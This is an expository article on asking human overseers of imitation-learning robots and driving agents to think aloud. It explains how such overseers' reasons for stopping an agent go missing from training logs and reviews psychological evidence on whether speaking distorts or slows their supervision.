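# Asking Human Overseers to Think Aloud While They Supervise Learning Agents

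## Supervising a learning agent and the reasons its log leaves out

Many robots and driving systems learn partly by copying people. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm uses the recording to train a policy, the rule that turns the agent's sensor readings into its next action. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains on a fixed set of demonstrations, and its errors tend to compound. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation that no demonstration covered, where its next choice is worse. Engineers therefore let the agent act while a person watches, and train it further on what that person does when things go wrong.

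An overseer watches a learning agent act and can stop it or take control. When the overseer steps in because of something the agent's sensors did not detect, the log records the intervention but not the reason. One proposed remedy is concurrent think-aloud, a method from psychology in which people speak their thoughts while they do a task. Recording overseers as they think aloud might capture the missing reasons. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such speech and whether speaking disturbs the task. Disturbance matters more than usual when the task is to stop a machine in time.

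### The supervision loop

A supervised session repeats a short cycle. The agent acts under its current policy while the overseer watches. When the overseer judges that the agent has gone wrong, or is about to, they take control, which is called an intervention or takeover. They control the agent for as many steps as they need and hand control back once it is safe. The software then adds the overseer's actions to the training examples, retrains the policy and starts the next run with the new version.

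Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, follow this cycle in simulated driving. At every time step they store the state, the action that the agent or overseer took, whether a takeover began, and a number for how much error the overseer was tolerating. A time-stamped record of what the agent observed and did is called a trajectory. They include the tolerance number, an unusual addition, because overseers are often late. In their model, the overseer keeps a running total of the agent's errors over a window of recent steps, such as thirty, and steps in once the total passes a threshold. A distracted or trusting overseer has a high threshold, so the trajectory may teach the agent how to miss the tree at the last moment but never how to stay on the path. When a person supervised, delays also arose without prompting. Sometimes the expert saw a slow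 mistake developing and waited to find out whether the agent would recover, and sometimes the expert took control too late to prevent the crash.

The timing of takeovers follows a pattern in robot manipulation as well. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and compared the moments when people took over with an estimate of how well placed the robot was to finish. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly distinguished these moments from others. Its progress over a stretch of time distinguished them better, because people tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground.

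### Who decides that the moment has come

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, sorts intervention methods by who decides when a person takes over. In human-gated methods, the person decides. One of the survey's examples is HG-DAgger, studied in simulated and real-world autonomous driving, in which the driver takes over in unsafe states and the driver's corrections become demonstrations for the next round of training. In robot-gated methods, such as ThriftyDAgger, the system decides and requests help. ThriftyDAgger passes control to a person when the current state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a set limit on human effort. In both kinds of method, the person supplies the corrective actions.

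The main argument for robot gating is that human gating burdens the supervisor with monitoring the robot without a break. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) makes this argument for its robot-gated method. Later designs automate more of the decision. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a system that learns to imitate the human's rule for stepping in. Tang and Zhi's *AutoIntervene* (2026) automates the handover in both directions. The operator receives control when the robot's proposed movements repeatedly have no support among successful past runs, and the policy gets it back when support returns.

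All these triggers depend on what the agent itself observes and does, so a robot-gated system cannot request help over something its sensors do not register. Only a person who is free to step in at any moment can react to it, which makes reasons missing from the log mostly a problem of human-gated supervision. The problem is smaller in robot-gated systems, where an operator who answers a request may choose a correction for reasons the robot cannot sense.

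### The cyclist behind the robot

Suppose a delivery robot with a forward-facing camera and no microphone is driving along a pavement. Its overseer hears a cyclist coming up behind it and presses stop. The cyclist then turns into a side street without entering the camera's view. The episode is shown below with invented times.

| Second | Forward camera | Action | In control | What the overseer hears (absent from the log) |
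|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear pavement | drive on | robot | street noise |
| 1 | clear pavement | drive on | robot | bicycle bell behind |
| 2 | clear pavement | stop | overseer | bell, closer |
| 6 | clear pavement | drive on | robot | street noise |

Without the last column, the log shows an ordinary stretch of pavement and a stop. The bell is a hidden cue, meaning information that led the overseer to intervene but is missing from the agent's observations.

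The overseer decided well and the log is accurate, but the logged example is poor training data. An algorithm that copies the overseer's actions receives an example of stopping on clear pavement. Some algorithms also treat the moments just before a takeover as situations to avoid, an approach that Zhu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, and these would count driving along clear pavement as a fault. The model of the overseer that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose does not capture the reason for the stop either. It computes the chance of a takeover only from recent states and actions, with one probability for when progress has stalled and another for all other times. The delivery robot was making good progress, so its stop would fall under the second probability, which in effect treats it as noise. That may be a fair simplification for a simulated manipulation task, where a supervisor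 can probably perceive little that the simulator does not record, but it is much harder to justify on a public street.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a close parallel. Human drivers react to car horns and screeching tyres. A self-driving car that learns from cameras alone has no record of those sounds, and its training may tie the driver's reaction to something visible instead. But if the cameras cover all the surrounding cars whose positions determine the honking, the learner can work out the right response from the images and match the driver. In the paper's example, no policy can do so without the side cameras. A rear camera on the delivery robot might likewise make the bell redundant, because a cue is hidden only if nothing else in the observations can stand in for it.

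Imitation experiments suggest that the loss is large when the missing information determines the action. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained robot policies to choose which arm to use. When the recordings lacked the visual evidence behind the choice, the policies picked the right arm half the time, no better than chance. After training on demonstrations in which the robot actively searched for that evidence, they picked the right arm every time. *RAIL* (2026) reports a similar contrast across four environments. Four imitation methods that had failed matched or came close to the teacher's performance once the learner received information matching the teacher's. Neither experiment involves an overseer stopping a robot, so they measure the effect of missing information but not how often real takeovers depend on it.

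### Filling in the reason

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that a log of takeovers separate the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed segments and record each takeover's trigger, the action the policy proposed, the action the robot executed and the outcome. It also recommends recording the purpose of the correction, because pulling back to protect something teaches a learner a different lesson from finishing the task for the robot. Software can fill in most of these fields, but not a trigger that no sensor detected. Emergency stops provide the least information. As *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out, a learner can infer from a stop that a behaviour should not continue, but not what should replace it.

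Designers can address the problem without asking overseers to speak. They can add the missing sensor, which works for cues that somebody thought of in advance. They can also limit the overseer to what the robot senses. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, trained small robots to push boxes into a bin, first from demonstrations by an operator who could see the whole workspace and then from demonstrations by an operator who saw only the robot's own camera stream. Every policy they evaluated did substantially better with the second kind of data. The study used a single practised operator and three runs per score, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the direction makes sense because an operator with the robot's view cannot act on anything the robot lacks. This solution suits demonstrations but not safety supervision,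 because an overseer who cannot hear the cyclist will not stop the robot.

The remaining option is to ask the overseer, and the simplest time to ask is afterwards. Zhu and colleagues obtained their tolerance numbers this way. They questioned the human expert after each takeover, and they note that the questions could wait until all the data had been collected. After that wait, overseers may still remember reasonably well how tolerant they were being, but it is harder to recall the particular sound that prompted the ninth stop of the morning.

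Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguish concurrent reports, in which people put information into words while attending to it, from retrospective reports, in which they answer questions about earlier thinking. Memory for individual episodes fades, especially over a long series of similar ones, and a person who no longer remembers may infer an answer instead. This can happen even when the report comes immediately afterward. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve anagrams, gambles, picture puzzles and sums. In some conditions the students worked silently and reported their thoughts right after each problem, and these reports showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. The study judged them against concurrent reports, so it shows that the two differ but assumes that the concurrent ones are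 closer to the truth.

In a think-aloud study, the experimenter asks people to say whatever comes to mind as they work and then analyses the transcript. The method went out of fashion in cognitive science largely because coding transcripts by hand took so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assigned 640 people to talk their way through arithmetic puzzles, and estimated that hand-coding the 4,947 usable recordings would take 816 hours. A language model coded them in under two hours for 74 dollars, though it agreed with human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. At a similar cost, it is conceivable to process an overseer's speech from whole shifts.

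Supervising a learning agent resembles commentary driving, a task Ericsson and Simon cite in which drivers report every traffic hazard they perceive while at the wheel. Ericsson and Simon class it as more demanding than plain thinking aloud because drivers have to keep checking whether each thing they notice counts as a hazard. An instruction to explain why one acts is more demanding still. On their theory, people can report heeded information, meaning whatever they are attending to at the moment, without much disturbance, but a demand for reasons may lead them to look for thoughts they would not otherwise have had. Asking overseers to "say why you are stopping" may therefore change their thinking more than asking them to "say what is on your mind."

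### Two ways a spoken record can fail

Russo and colleagues separate two faults. The first is reactivity, any change in speed, accuracy or choices caused by having to speak. For example, an overseer who is halfway through a remark about a kerb when the bell rings might press stop a second later than she would have in silence. Talking about hazards could also make her jumpy, so that she stops for a cyclist she would normally have let pass. The usual test compares people who speak with a silent control, in which people do the same task without speaking.

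The second fault concerns veridicality, or how closely a spoken report matches the overseer's actual thinking. An overseer who stops for the bell may say nothing about it, which is an error of omission, or she may talk about a pedestrian ahead who had no part in the decision, which is an error of commission. Russo and colleagues consider commission usually the more serious error, because an analyst will treat the invented thoughts as real. This seems right for a learning agent too, since a false reason adds a wrong lesson to the log, while an omitted one leaves it no worse than before.

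They argue that reactivity has to be tested first, because there is little point in checking the accuracy of a report on thinking that the speech has already altered. Reactivity is also easier to test, because speed and accuracy can be measured, whereas checking veridicality requires other evidence of what the person was thinking.

One of their judgements does not apply to supervision. They think slower responses alone seldom matter, because few psychological theories predict timing in such detail for tasks longer than a few seconds. But an overseer's usefulness can depend entirely on reacting within seconds, because the cyclist keeps moving while she talks.

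### What is in dispute

The first dispute is whether speaking slows or changes interventions. Slowing would lengthen the intervention delay, the time from the appearance of a cue to the takeover. In the puzzle study by Wurgaft and colleagues, people who thought aloud took 125.1 seconds on average, against 117.7 for the silent control group. That difference, on arithmetic puzzles lasting about two minutes, is little evidence for or against a slowdown in a decision that takes one second. The slowdown might vanish when the cue is sudden and the response is a single button, or it might grow when the overseer's attention is already stretched.

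Even if thinking aloud doesn't change overseers' reaction times, they may not name the cue that made them act. An experienced overseer may press stop before forming any thought she could put into words. Asked to keep talking, she might then give whatever explanation is most plausible, and on the pavement a plausible explanation is easy to find. To catch this, a researcher has to know the true cue independently, for instance by staging it.

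The last dispute is whether anyone can match the overseer's words to the agent's actions, given speech lag, the time from noticing a cue to saying the word for it. In the cyclist example, the bell rings at second 1 and the robot stops at second 2. If the overseer says "bike" at second 3, a program that attaches each word to the current camera frame will pair it with a stationary robot on clear pavement. A constant lag would be easy to subtract, but one that varies with the person, the cue and the sentence the overseer is already saying could lead the program to attach the word to the wrong moment. On a busy street, it might match the word to a different stop that happened at about the same time.

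## The case that spoken thoughts are a faithful record

The case for trusting an overseer's speech rests on a theory of how people turn thoughts into words, which Ericsson and Simon proposed in 1980. At the time, many psychologists dismissed what participants said about their own thinking as introspection, a discredited method in which observers looked inward and described what they found. Yet the same psychologists accepted a participant's spoken answer as proof that the participant had solved a problem, because it is hard to imagine how a person could state the answer without having found it. Ericsson and Simon argued that what people say on the way to the answer deserves similar treatment, provided that researchers understand how people come to say it. Psychologists need a theory of speaking to use speech as data, just as a physicist needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance to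 weigh an object.

### From attention to speech

Their model has three kinds of memory. Sensory stores hold sights and sounds for a moment. Long-term memory is large and lasting but slow to search. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and new items push out old ones. People can report what is in short-term memory directly, while they are attending to it, but they must first retrieve anything else from long-term memory or work it out.

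Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head might hold in mind, at different points, the two numbers, a carried 3 and the partial result 315. She can say any of these aloud, but she can't say how she knows that 7 times 5 is 35, because she recalls that answer from long-term memory in one step. On this account, short-term memory registers only steps that last a second or two, and an overseer may hear a bell and press stop in less time than that.

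If a bell rings behind the delivery robot, the overseer recognises the sound within about a tenth of a second. The intermediate stages of recognition are not kept in memory, so she cannot report which qualities of the sound distinguished a bicycle bell from a shop door's bell. The result, "bicycle", enters short-term memory, and she can say it.

The model also implies that an overseer's spoken thoughts may be incomplete. Loud noises and sudden movements at the edge of vision interrupt attention, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to report such interruptions less completely than an orderly train of thought. People under heavy mental load tend to stop talking. Practice makes a skill roughly ten times faster, but the intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. When information leads straight to the right action, it may be gone before the person can say it. A skilled overseer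 who stops for a bell might meet all of these conditions at once.

The theory therefore implies that researchers can trust the record for what it contains. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a protocol "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". An overseer who says "bike" just before she stops was very probably attending to a bike, but she may also stop for a bike without mentioning it.

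Their later work is more optimistic about experts. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, report that skilled performers have not automated their thinking, and that when they think aloud they voice the planning and evaluation that make them good. In the chess research they cite, strong players thought aloud while choosing the best move in an unfamiliar position, and their ability to find it correlated with their tournament strength. However, chess players have time to plan, and the position does not change while they talk. An expert overseer may have a lot to say while she watches a robot approach a junction, but almost nothing to say about a decision to stop it that took her less than a second.

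### Three levels of verbalisation

On this theory, how much speaking disturbs thinking depends on how much work it takes to put the thought into words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels. The table gives an invented utterance for each, with the effects the model implies.

| Level | What the speaker does | What an overseer might say | Time | Accuracy and course of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
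| 1 | voices words already in mind | "Keep left, keep left" | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | puts an image or sound into words | "Bell... bike" | may lengthen | largely unchanged, but some thoughts go unspoken |
| 3 | selects, describes or explains | "I'm stopping because a cyclist might hit the robot" | usually lengthens | may change |

At Level 1, an overseer says her inner speech out loud, such as a rule she is silently repeating to herself. At Level 2, she must find a word for something she saw or heard, which takes a little time and attention. She still attends to the same things, so under the model she may work more slowly but should make the same decisions. Level 3 covers more demanding requests, such as commentary driving and explanation prompts, which require extra thoughts that can change what she does next.

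Most of what an overseer attends to is visual or audible, so even well-run think-aloud sessions will usually sit at Level 2. For such tasks, Ericsson and Simon predict that the effect of thinking aloud depends on practice. If the task is not yet automatic, people who try to follow the instruction to think aloud will work more slowly, because they spend time putting what they perceive into words. If it has become automatic, they will work at the usual speed and say little. A new overseer would therefore tend to give a fuller record but work more slowly, while a veteran would tend to give a thinner record with little or no slowdown.

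### The early experiments

By 1980, few experiments had tested talkers and silent controls under identical conditions. In one that did, Karpf showed people slides of paired letters that varied in size, colour and other features, and asked them to work out which feature marked the correct letter. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50 per cent longer, as Level 2 would suggest. Other comparisons were less controlled. Seven people who talked their way through logic proofs explored much the same dead ends as 64 people other investigators had tested in silence. In a sliding-tile puzzle, talkers made more moves than silent players on the first several problems, perhaps because the silent players planned further ahead. But the silent players typed their moves while the talkers dictated them, so we can't tell whether talking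 caused the difference.

Requests for reasons had larger effects. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Those who had to state a reason for every move solved the training puzzles in fewer moves and then did much better on a harder one. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment and added a group who gave their reasons silently to themselves. That group improved as much as the group who spoke, which suggests that the improvement came from having to find a reason, not from saying it aloud.

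A study of clinical judgement is closer to supervision, because its participants were skilled. Psychologists who had to explain their judgements took two or three times as long as they did in silence. They also seem to have weighed the evidence differently, since a statistical model fitted to their earlier silent judgements predicted their later ones less well than it did for colleagues who stayed silent throughout. Ericsson and Simon take this to mean that people who explain a practised judgement reason their way to it instead of recognising the answer. An experienced overseer who has to justify her stops might also switch to reasoning, which is slower.

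Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed a mismatch between what people said while doing a task and what they did. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8 per cent of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. Dulany and O'Connell showed that lucky guesses could account for the gap. If people know the right pile on a fraction *k* of trials and guess between two piles on the rest, the share they place correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.718 gives *k* = 0.436, slightly below the share of trials on which they stated such a rule. Dulany and O'Connell also compared each stated rule with the matching card placement, and the two disagreed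 on 11 of 34,408 trials.

This agreement is impressive, but it is easy to check in card sorting because a sorting rule determines which pile each card belongs in. An overseer who says "bike" hasn't said whether or when she will stop, so nobody can test her speech against her actions as directly.

Speech can correct a reading of behaviour that looks obvious. The cognitive reflection test asks questions that have a tempting wrong answer, and researchers conventionally score each response as reflective or unreflective from the answer alone. *Tell Us What You Really Think* reports that when people thought aloud during the test, the recordings showed that this convention mislabelled between 19 and 31 per cent of responses. A program that uses the timing of an overseer's stop press to guess her reason is likewise inferring thinking from an action.

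The best-known attack on self-reports came from Nisbett and Wilson in 1977. They reviewed experiments in which people could not say what had influenced them, or named the wrong influence, and did no better than outside observers who were guessing. Ericsson and Simon accepted the findings but not the conclusion. They replied that in many of those experiments, researchers asked their questions long after the event, or asked for something that had never been in anyone's mind, such as how a person would have behaved under other conditions. People answer such questions with a plausible theory because they have no memory to consult. In defending thinking aloud this way, Ericsson and Simon also conceded that people can give confident but mistaken answers to questions about causes.

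### Instructions, practice and reminders

Think-aloud instructions must tell participants to concentrate on the task and merely voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. Ericsson and Simon consider undisturbed focus on the task perhaps the most important condition. They add practice tasks because people, especially students, have a deeply ingrained expectation of explaining themselves to a listener.

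In one task, people multiply 24 by 36 in their heads while thinking aloud. They say fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", and each fragment matches a step in the calculation. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2, plus the carried 2, is 14, which gives 144 as the first partial product. Thirty times 24 is 720, and the two partial products add up to 864. A listener who knows arithmetic can reconstruct the method although the speaker never described it. Ericsson and Simon take the broken grammar as a sign that the speaker is thinking aloud rather than explaining. People who are thinking aloud seldom finish their sentences or correct their slips, whereas people who are explaining monitor and repair what they say so that the listener can follow.

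The tasks used to practise thinking aloud vary. School pupils in the 2026 study *Attitudes Towards Sport in Early Adolescence* thought aloud while counting the windows in their homes. Children who tested a health website in *A Web-Based Interactive Tool to Reduce Childhood Obesity Risk* practised by turning up the volume on a tablet.

Once the real task begins, the researcher speaks only when the participant falls silent, and then says only something neutral such as "keep talking". Güss (2018), in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, contrasts this reminder with "Tell me why you did this". The reminder probably leaves thinking undisturbed, while the second request intervenes in it by calling for a specific answer. An engineer building a recording system might treat the two as interchangeable.

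Researchers can easily drift from asking people to voice their thoughts to asking them to observe themselves, especially in work that resembles supervision. *Think Aloud Protocol Applied in Naturalistic Driving for Driving Rules Generation* describes a method for deriving models of driving from what drivers say on real roads. It asks drivers to report what they are looking at, thinking about and doing, but only the request for thoughts is plainly think-aloud. Ericsson and Simon point out that people often do not attend to where they are looking or how they are moving, and must start observing themselves to report it. This gives drivers an extra task. Their reports may still be useful for building a model of the road, but they are weaker evidence of how the drivers would have thought in silence.

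An audience also affects what people say. Ericsson and Simon note that people suppress many of their thoughts around others, and that a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would often frighten or confuse the patient. Think-aloud researchers reduce this pressure by keeping the listener in the background. But an overseer who knows that her employer stores the recording may still leave out that she was bored or that she pressed stop by accident.

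### The 2011 meta-analysis

The revised edition of *Protocol Analysis*, the book in which Ericsson and Simon developed their 1980 theory, added about 30 newer studies, and in 1998 they wrote that the evidence remained consistent with their account. The fullest test came in 2011, when Fox, Ericsson and Best published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with a silent control group.

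Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −.03, which is too small to tell apart from zero. With groups of equal size, this means that people who thought aloud scored about six hundredths of a standard deviation lower than silent controls. The result held after adjusting for other factors, including whether the task was mainly visual. People who were asked to describe or explain did better than silent controls. All the procedures, including thinking aloud, tended to lengthen the time people took.

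These results fit the theory well, supporting the distinction Ericsson and Simon had drawn in advance between voicing a thought and explaining it. They had also expected people to slow down when putting images into words. One of the two helped write this test of their theory, so independent confirmation would be welcome. An average near zero can also hide effects in particular groups. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. Fox co-wrote both papers, so he is unlikely to have overlooked such exceptions. For supervision, the question is whether thinking aloud would change how a particular overseer performs a particular job.

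The meta-analysis is much less reassuring about tasks with a deadline. Its summary gives no separate figure for them, and there are reasons to doubt that many of the 94 studies used them. Ericsson and Simon observed in 1980 that most experiments played down speed and told participants to take their time. None of the tasks in the early comparisons of talking with silence that they describe required an answer before events moved on. Commentary driving does require this, but they do not report how the commentary affected the driving. If most of the tasks in the meta-analysis had set hard deadlines, the extra time taken by thinking aloud should have lowered the pooled scores, but they barely changed. This suggests that most participants could probably take the extra time they needed.

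An overseer's correct decision may come too late if it is delayed by a second, but a typical study would record no loss of accuracy. The meta-analysis therefore gives fair grounds to expect that thinking aloud will not change which situations an overseer judges to be dangerous, but it does not estimate how much thinking aloud slows her response. Its finding on time is a reason to measure that delay.

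### Schooler's comment

The psychologist Jonathan Schooler published a comment on the meta-analysis the same year, imagining how William James, an advocate of introspection, might have responded. Schooler thought James would welcome thinking aloud as a rigorous form of introspection but would warn against overlooking its limits. Thinking aloud readily captures well-formed verbal thoughts but is less able to capture half-formed ones, such as an overseer's sense that the robot is steering oddly before she can say what is odd.

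Schooler also objected that showing that speaking leaves performance unchanged does not show that the speech is accurate. He noted, too, that in other experiments putting things into words had sometimes made people perform worse.

*A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* summarises Ericsson and Fox's reply to the objection that thinking aloud is introspection. A person who thinks aloud concentrates on a challenging task and voices the thoughts that enter attention, without examining them as an introspective observer would. This distinction is sound and explains why the instructions forbid description.

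The theory also accounts for experiments in which putting things into words made people perform worse. In some of the best known, which tested memory for faces, experimenters told people to describe each feature in as much detail as possible and to keep going for five minutes. This is a Level 3 request because it prescribes what people must say, and Ericsson and Simon expect such requests to change thinking. The experiments therefore do not contradict the meta-analysis. They do show that directed description can worsen performance, although the pooled average for describing and explaining was an improvement.

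Schooler's point about accuracy is harder to answer. It concerns veridicality, which Russo and colleagues separate from reactivity. A silent control cannot test it, because an overseer who never mentioned the bell could still perform exactly as she would in silence. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts omissions of this kind, but that does not help a learning agent that needs the missing word.

### Asking an overseer why

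The finding of almost no effect on performance (r = −.03) does not cover asking overseers to say why they intervened. That request is an explanation prompt, like those that did change performance. Ericsson and Simon also doubt that people can always give a reason, because in many activities the reasons for an action may not be available "directly or even at all".

The theory implies that such a prompt does little harm when the person already has the information in mind. An overseer who has watched the robot drift towards a kerb for ten seconds, debating whether to step in, will have a reason ready. If she instead takes over because the bell sounds, she may know only that she heard it and pressed. If she then says "The cyclist might have hit the robot", she could be making up a reason because she was asked for one. A designer cannot know in advance which kind of takeover is coming, so a standing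 instruction to give reasons applies to both.

That instruction may also affect an overseer before she gives any reasons. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may change how they work so that they can supply the requested information next time. An overseer who expects to justify every stop might plan more carefully, as the puzzle solvers did, and so supervise better. She might also hesitate over a stop that she cannot yet justify. In either case the log would record a different style of supervision from her silent one, and an agent trained on the log would learn from that style.

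The wording of a question also affects how strong its answer is as evidence. Ericsson and Simon compare a person who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" with one who mentions X without being asked. The unprompted mention is stronger evidence, because someone can agree to a suggestion without consulting any memory of what happened. So an overseer who says "bike" on her own provides better evidence than one who answers "yes" to "Did you stop for the cyclist?", even though the second exchange produces a tidier log entry.

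Ericsson and Simon would leave it to the researcher to explain the overseer's decisions. If she says "bike" and presses stop, the researcher concludes that the bike was the reason. This keeps her speech within what their theory covers, but the researcher has to decide which of several fragments explains a stop, and he has none to use if she said nothing in the seconds before it.

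## The case that speaking changes how people perform

Russo and colleagues concluded in 1989 that researchers should test whether thinking aloud changes performance on a task, even when theory predicts that it won't. They had tested the predictions of Ericsson and Simon's theory about which tasks thinking aloud leaves undisturbed. If those predictions were reliable, researchers could record overseers thinking aloud on such tasks without running an experiment first.

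Russo and colleagues found fourteen studies that compared thinking aloud with silent work under suitable instructions. Four of the seven studies that set out to test the method found at least a weak effect. In three of these, people took longer. In the fourth, people solved fewer problems within a fixed period, and it was unclear whether they had worked more slowly or made more mistakes. The other seven studies checked only in passing whether talking changed performance, and none found that it did. But they typically used fewer people and fewer trials, and some reported speed or accuracy but not both. Russo and colleagues also worried that experimenters who discovered that talking had altered their task would drop the data.

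### Four tasks, aloud and in silence

The 24 students in the 1989 experiment worked on a different kind of problem in each of four test sessions. They worked silently in one session, thought aloud in another and reported their thoughts afterwards in the other two. Each session had 10 practice problems and 45 test problems, and students earned five cents for every correct answer. If a student who was meant to be thinking aloud fell silent for more than a few seconds, the experimenter said "Please tell me what you are thinking". The experimenter had to do this about once in 50 problems.

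Russo and colleagues picked two tasks that the theory treats as safe, because people can hold the material in mind as words or numbers. One was solving anagrams, such as turning GORRI into "rigor". In the other, students had to pick whichever of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, which is the probability times the prize. For example, a .32 chance of $6.90 has an expected payoff of $2.21 and a .54 chance of $4.30 has one of $2.32, so the second gamble is correct.

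Under the theory, talking was more likely to interfere with the other two tasks. In mental addition, students summed three three-digit numbers column by column without looking back at a finished column, so they had to keep partial results in mind. Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could interfere with that kind of rehearsal. The last task was Raven's Matrices, a picture-pattern test in which speakers have to put shapes into words.

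| Task | Expectation from the theory | Share correct, aloud against silent | Seconds, silent | Seconds, aloud | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | safe, perhaps slower | no reliable change | 14.2 | 20.4 | 44% |
| Gambles | safe, perhaps slower | up 20 points | 33.8 | 41.2 | 22% |
| Mental addition | at risk | down 14 points | 14.8 | 15.9 | 7% |
| Raven's Matrices | at risk | no reliable change | 35.8 | 38.4 | 7% |

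The times cover correct answers only. Neither 7 per cent increase was reliable by itself, but the slowdown across all four tasks together was clear. People sometimes get more right because they take longer, and that may have happened with the gambles. Extra time can't explain the addition results, where the students who talked were slightly slower and made more mistakes.

Thinking aloud made no reliable difference to average accuracy across the four tasks, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. The near-zero average in the 2011 meta-analysis could likewise combine gains on some tasks with losses on others.

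One weakness of the experiment is that each student did each task under only one condition, so the silent and spoken figures for any task come from two different groups of six people. Each group answered 270 test problems, but one or two students who were unusually good at arithmetic could still have shifted the result. Another weakness is that students practised every reporting method on a fifth task in the first session, including a method that asked them to explain why they had looked where they did. Russo and colleagues could not rule out that this practice affected the later sessions. If it taught students to explain themselves, some of the gain on gambles may have come from explaining, which Ericsson and Simon already expected to change performance.

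### Where the predictions failed

The theory did reasonably well on two of the tasks. Addition suffered, in line with the warning about memory load, and the anagram solvers slowed down without losing accuracy, which is consistent with the theory. The theory did badly on the gambles, where it predicted no change in accuracy but accuracy rose from roughly 70% to roughly 90%. It also implied that pictures might cause trouble, yet Raven's Matrices was the only task with no reliable change in accuracy or time. That failure is milder, because the theory raised only the possibility of trouble and a comparison of six people per group could easily fail to detect a small slowdown.

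A later experiment found that thinking aloud hurt performance on a task where harm seems even less likely than with anagrams. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each showing how two factors affected a third quantity, such as how plant density and nitrogen affected a maize crop. The graph stayed in view, so the students had little to remember, and they had no time limit. One group thought aloud as they worked out what each graph meant. Another studied it silently and then told the experimenter what they had understood. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly.

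That comparison gave the silent students an advantage, because they could tidy up their interpretation before presenting it. Ali and Peebles therefore had a third group think aloud and then summarise, and a fourth think aloud alone in the room. Both groups did about as well as the students who only thought aloud, so neither the summary nor the experimenter's presence seems to explain the gap. The study had 15 people in each group, so it is decent evidence for one task but not the definitive demonstration that Ali and Peebles claim.

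Speaking can also change how people decide without changing what they decide. Russo and colleagues cite a study by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people who had thought aloud chose the same products as people who had not, but compared them more by feature and less by brand. An overseer might likewise stop the robot at all the usual moments but reach those decisions differently when she is talking. The reasons she recorded would then describe a way of supervising that she uses only when asked to speak.

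### Four possible causes

Russo and colleagues proposed four mechanisms that could produce such changes, and stressed that they were speculating after the fact.

The most obvious reason speaking might change performance is that it takes work. A speaker has to find words for thoughts that are not yet in words, expand private shorthand so that a listener can follow it, keep her voice up and remember to keep going. Russo and colleagues think this work uses whatever capacity the task leaves spare. When there is none, people can either take capacity away from the task or stop talking. An overseer watching a robot on an empty pavement has plenty to spare. At a crowded crossing she may react late, or she may go quiet and leave a gap in the recording at just the sort of takeover that an engineer most wants explained. Telling her to keep talking makes a late reaction more likely.

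Saying something aloud also often makes it easier to remember. The benefit seems to come from hearing the words, since it makes little difference whether the person or the experimenter says them. An overseer who has said "child by the gate" may still have the child in mind half a minute later, and stop the agent sooner than if she had stayed silent. But her own voice may also make it harder to hear a bicycle bell. Hearing and speaking do interfere with each other to some extent. In *Interference in speaking while hearing and vice versa*, people took about 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to name a picture when they also had to listen for a particular syllable. This is a tiny delay in speaking, so it doesn't show how often someone who is talking would miss a bell.

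A third possibility is learning. Talking can help people reflect on what they are doing and find better methods. Russo and colleagues expected this less in tasks with a fixed procedure than in tasks that people can approach in many ways, such as anagrams and Raven's Matrices. Their results give it little support, because accuracy did not reliably rise on either of those two tasks. Supervision is also open-ended, though, and it lasts much longer than a laboratory session. An overseer who talks through her shifts for a month might notice that the robot tends to swerve after crossing a driveway, and start stepping in earlier. She would be a better overseer, but her log would mix her old habits with her new ones, and a one-hour comparison with a silent control would miss the change.

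The last possible explanation is extra care. People who think aloud know that someone will hear their mistakes. Choosing between gambles by multiplying in one's head is tedious, and in private people are tempted to take shortcuts, such as picking the bigger prize. Russo and colleagues suspect that students with a listener took fewer shortcuts, which would explain why they were slower and more accurate. They cite an experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which people who had to answer publicly for their predictions about others' personalities thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately than anonymous participants. An overseer who knows that her employer will play back the tape might watch more closely. She might also stop the robot over smaller doubts, and an agent trained on her log would then learn from decisions more cautious than those the overseer normally makes.

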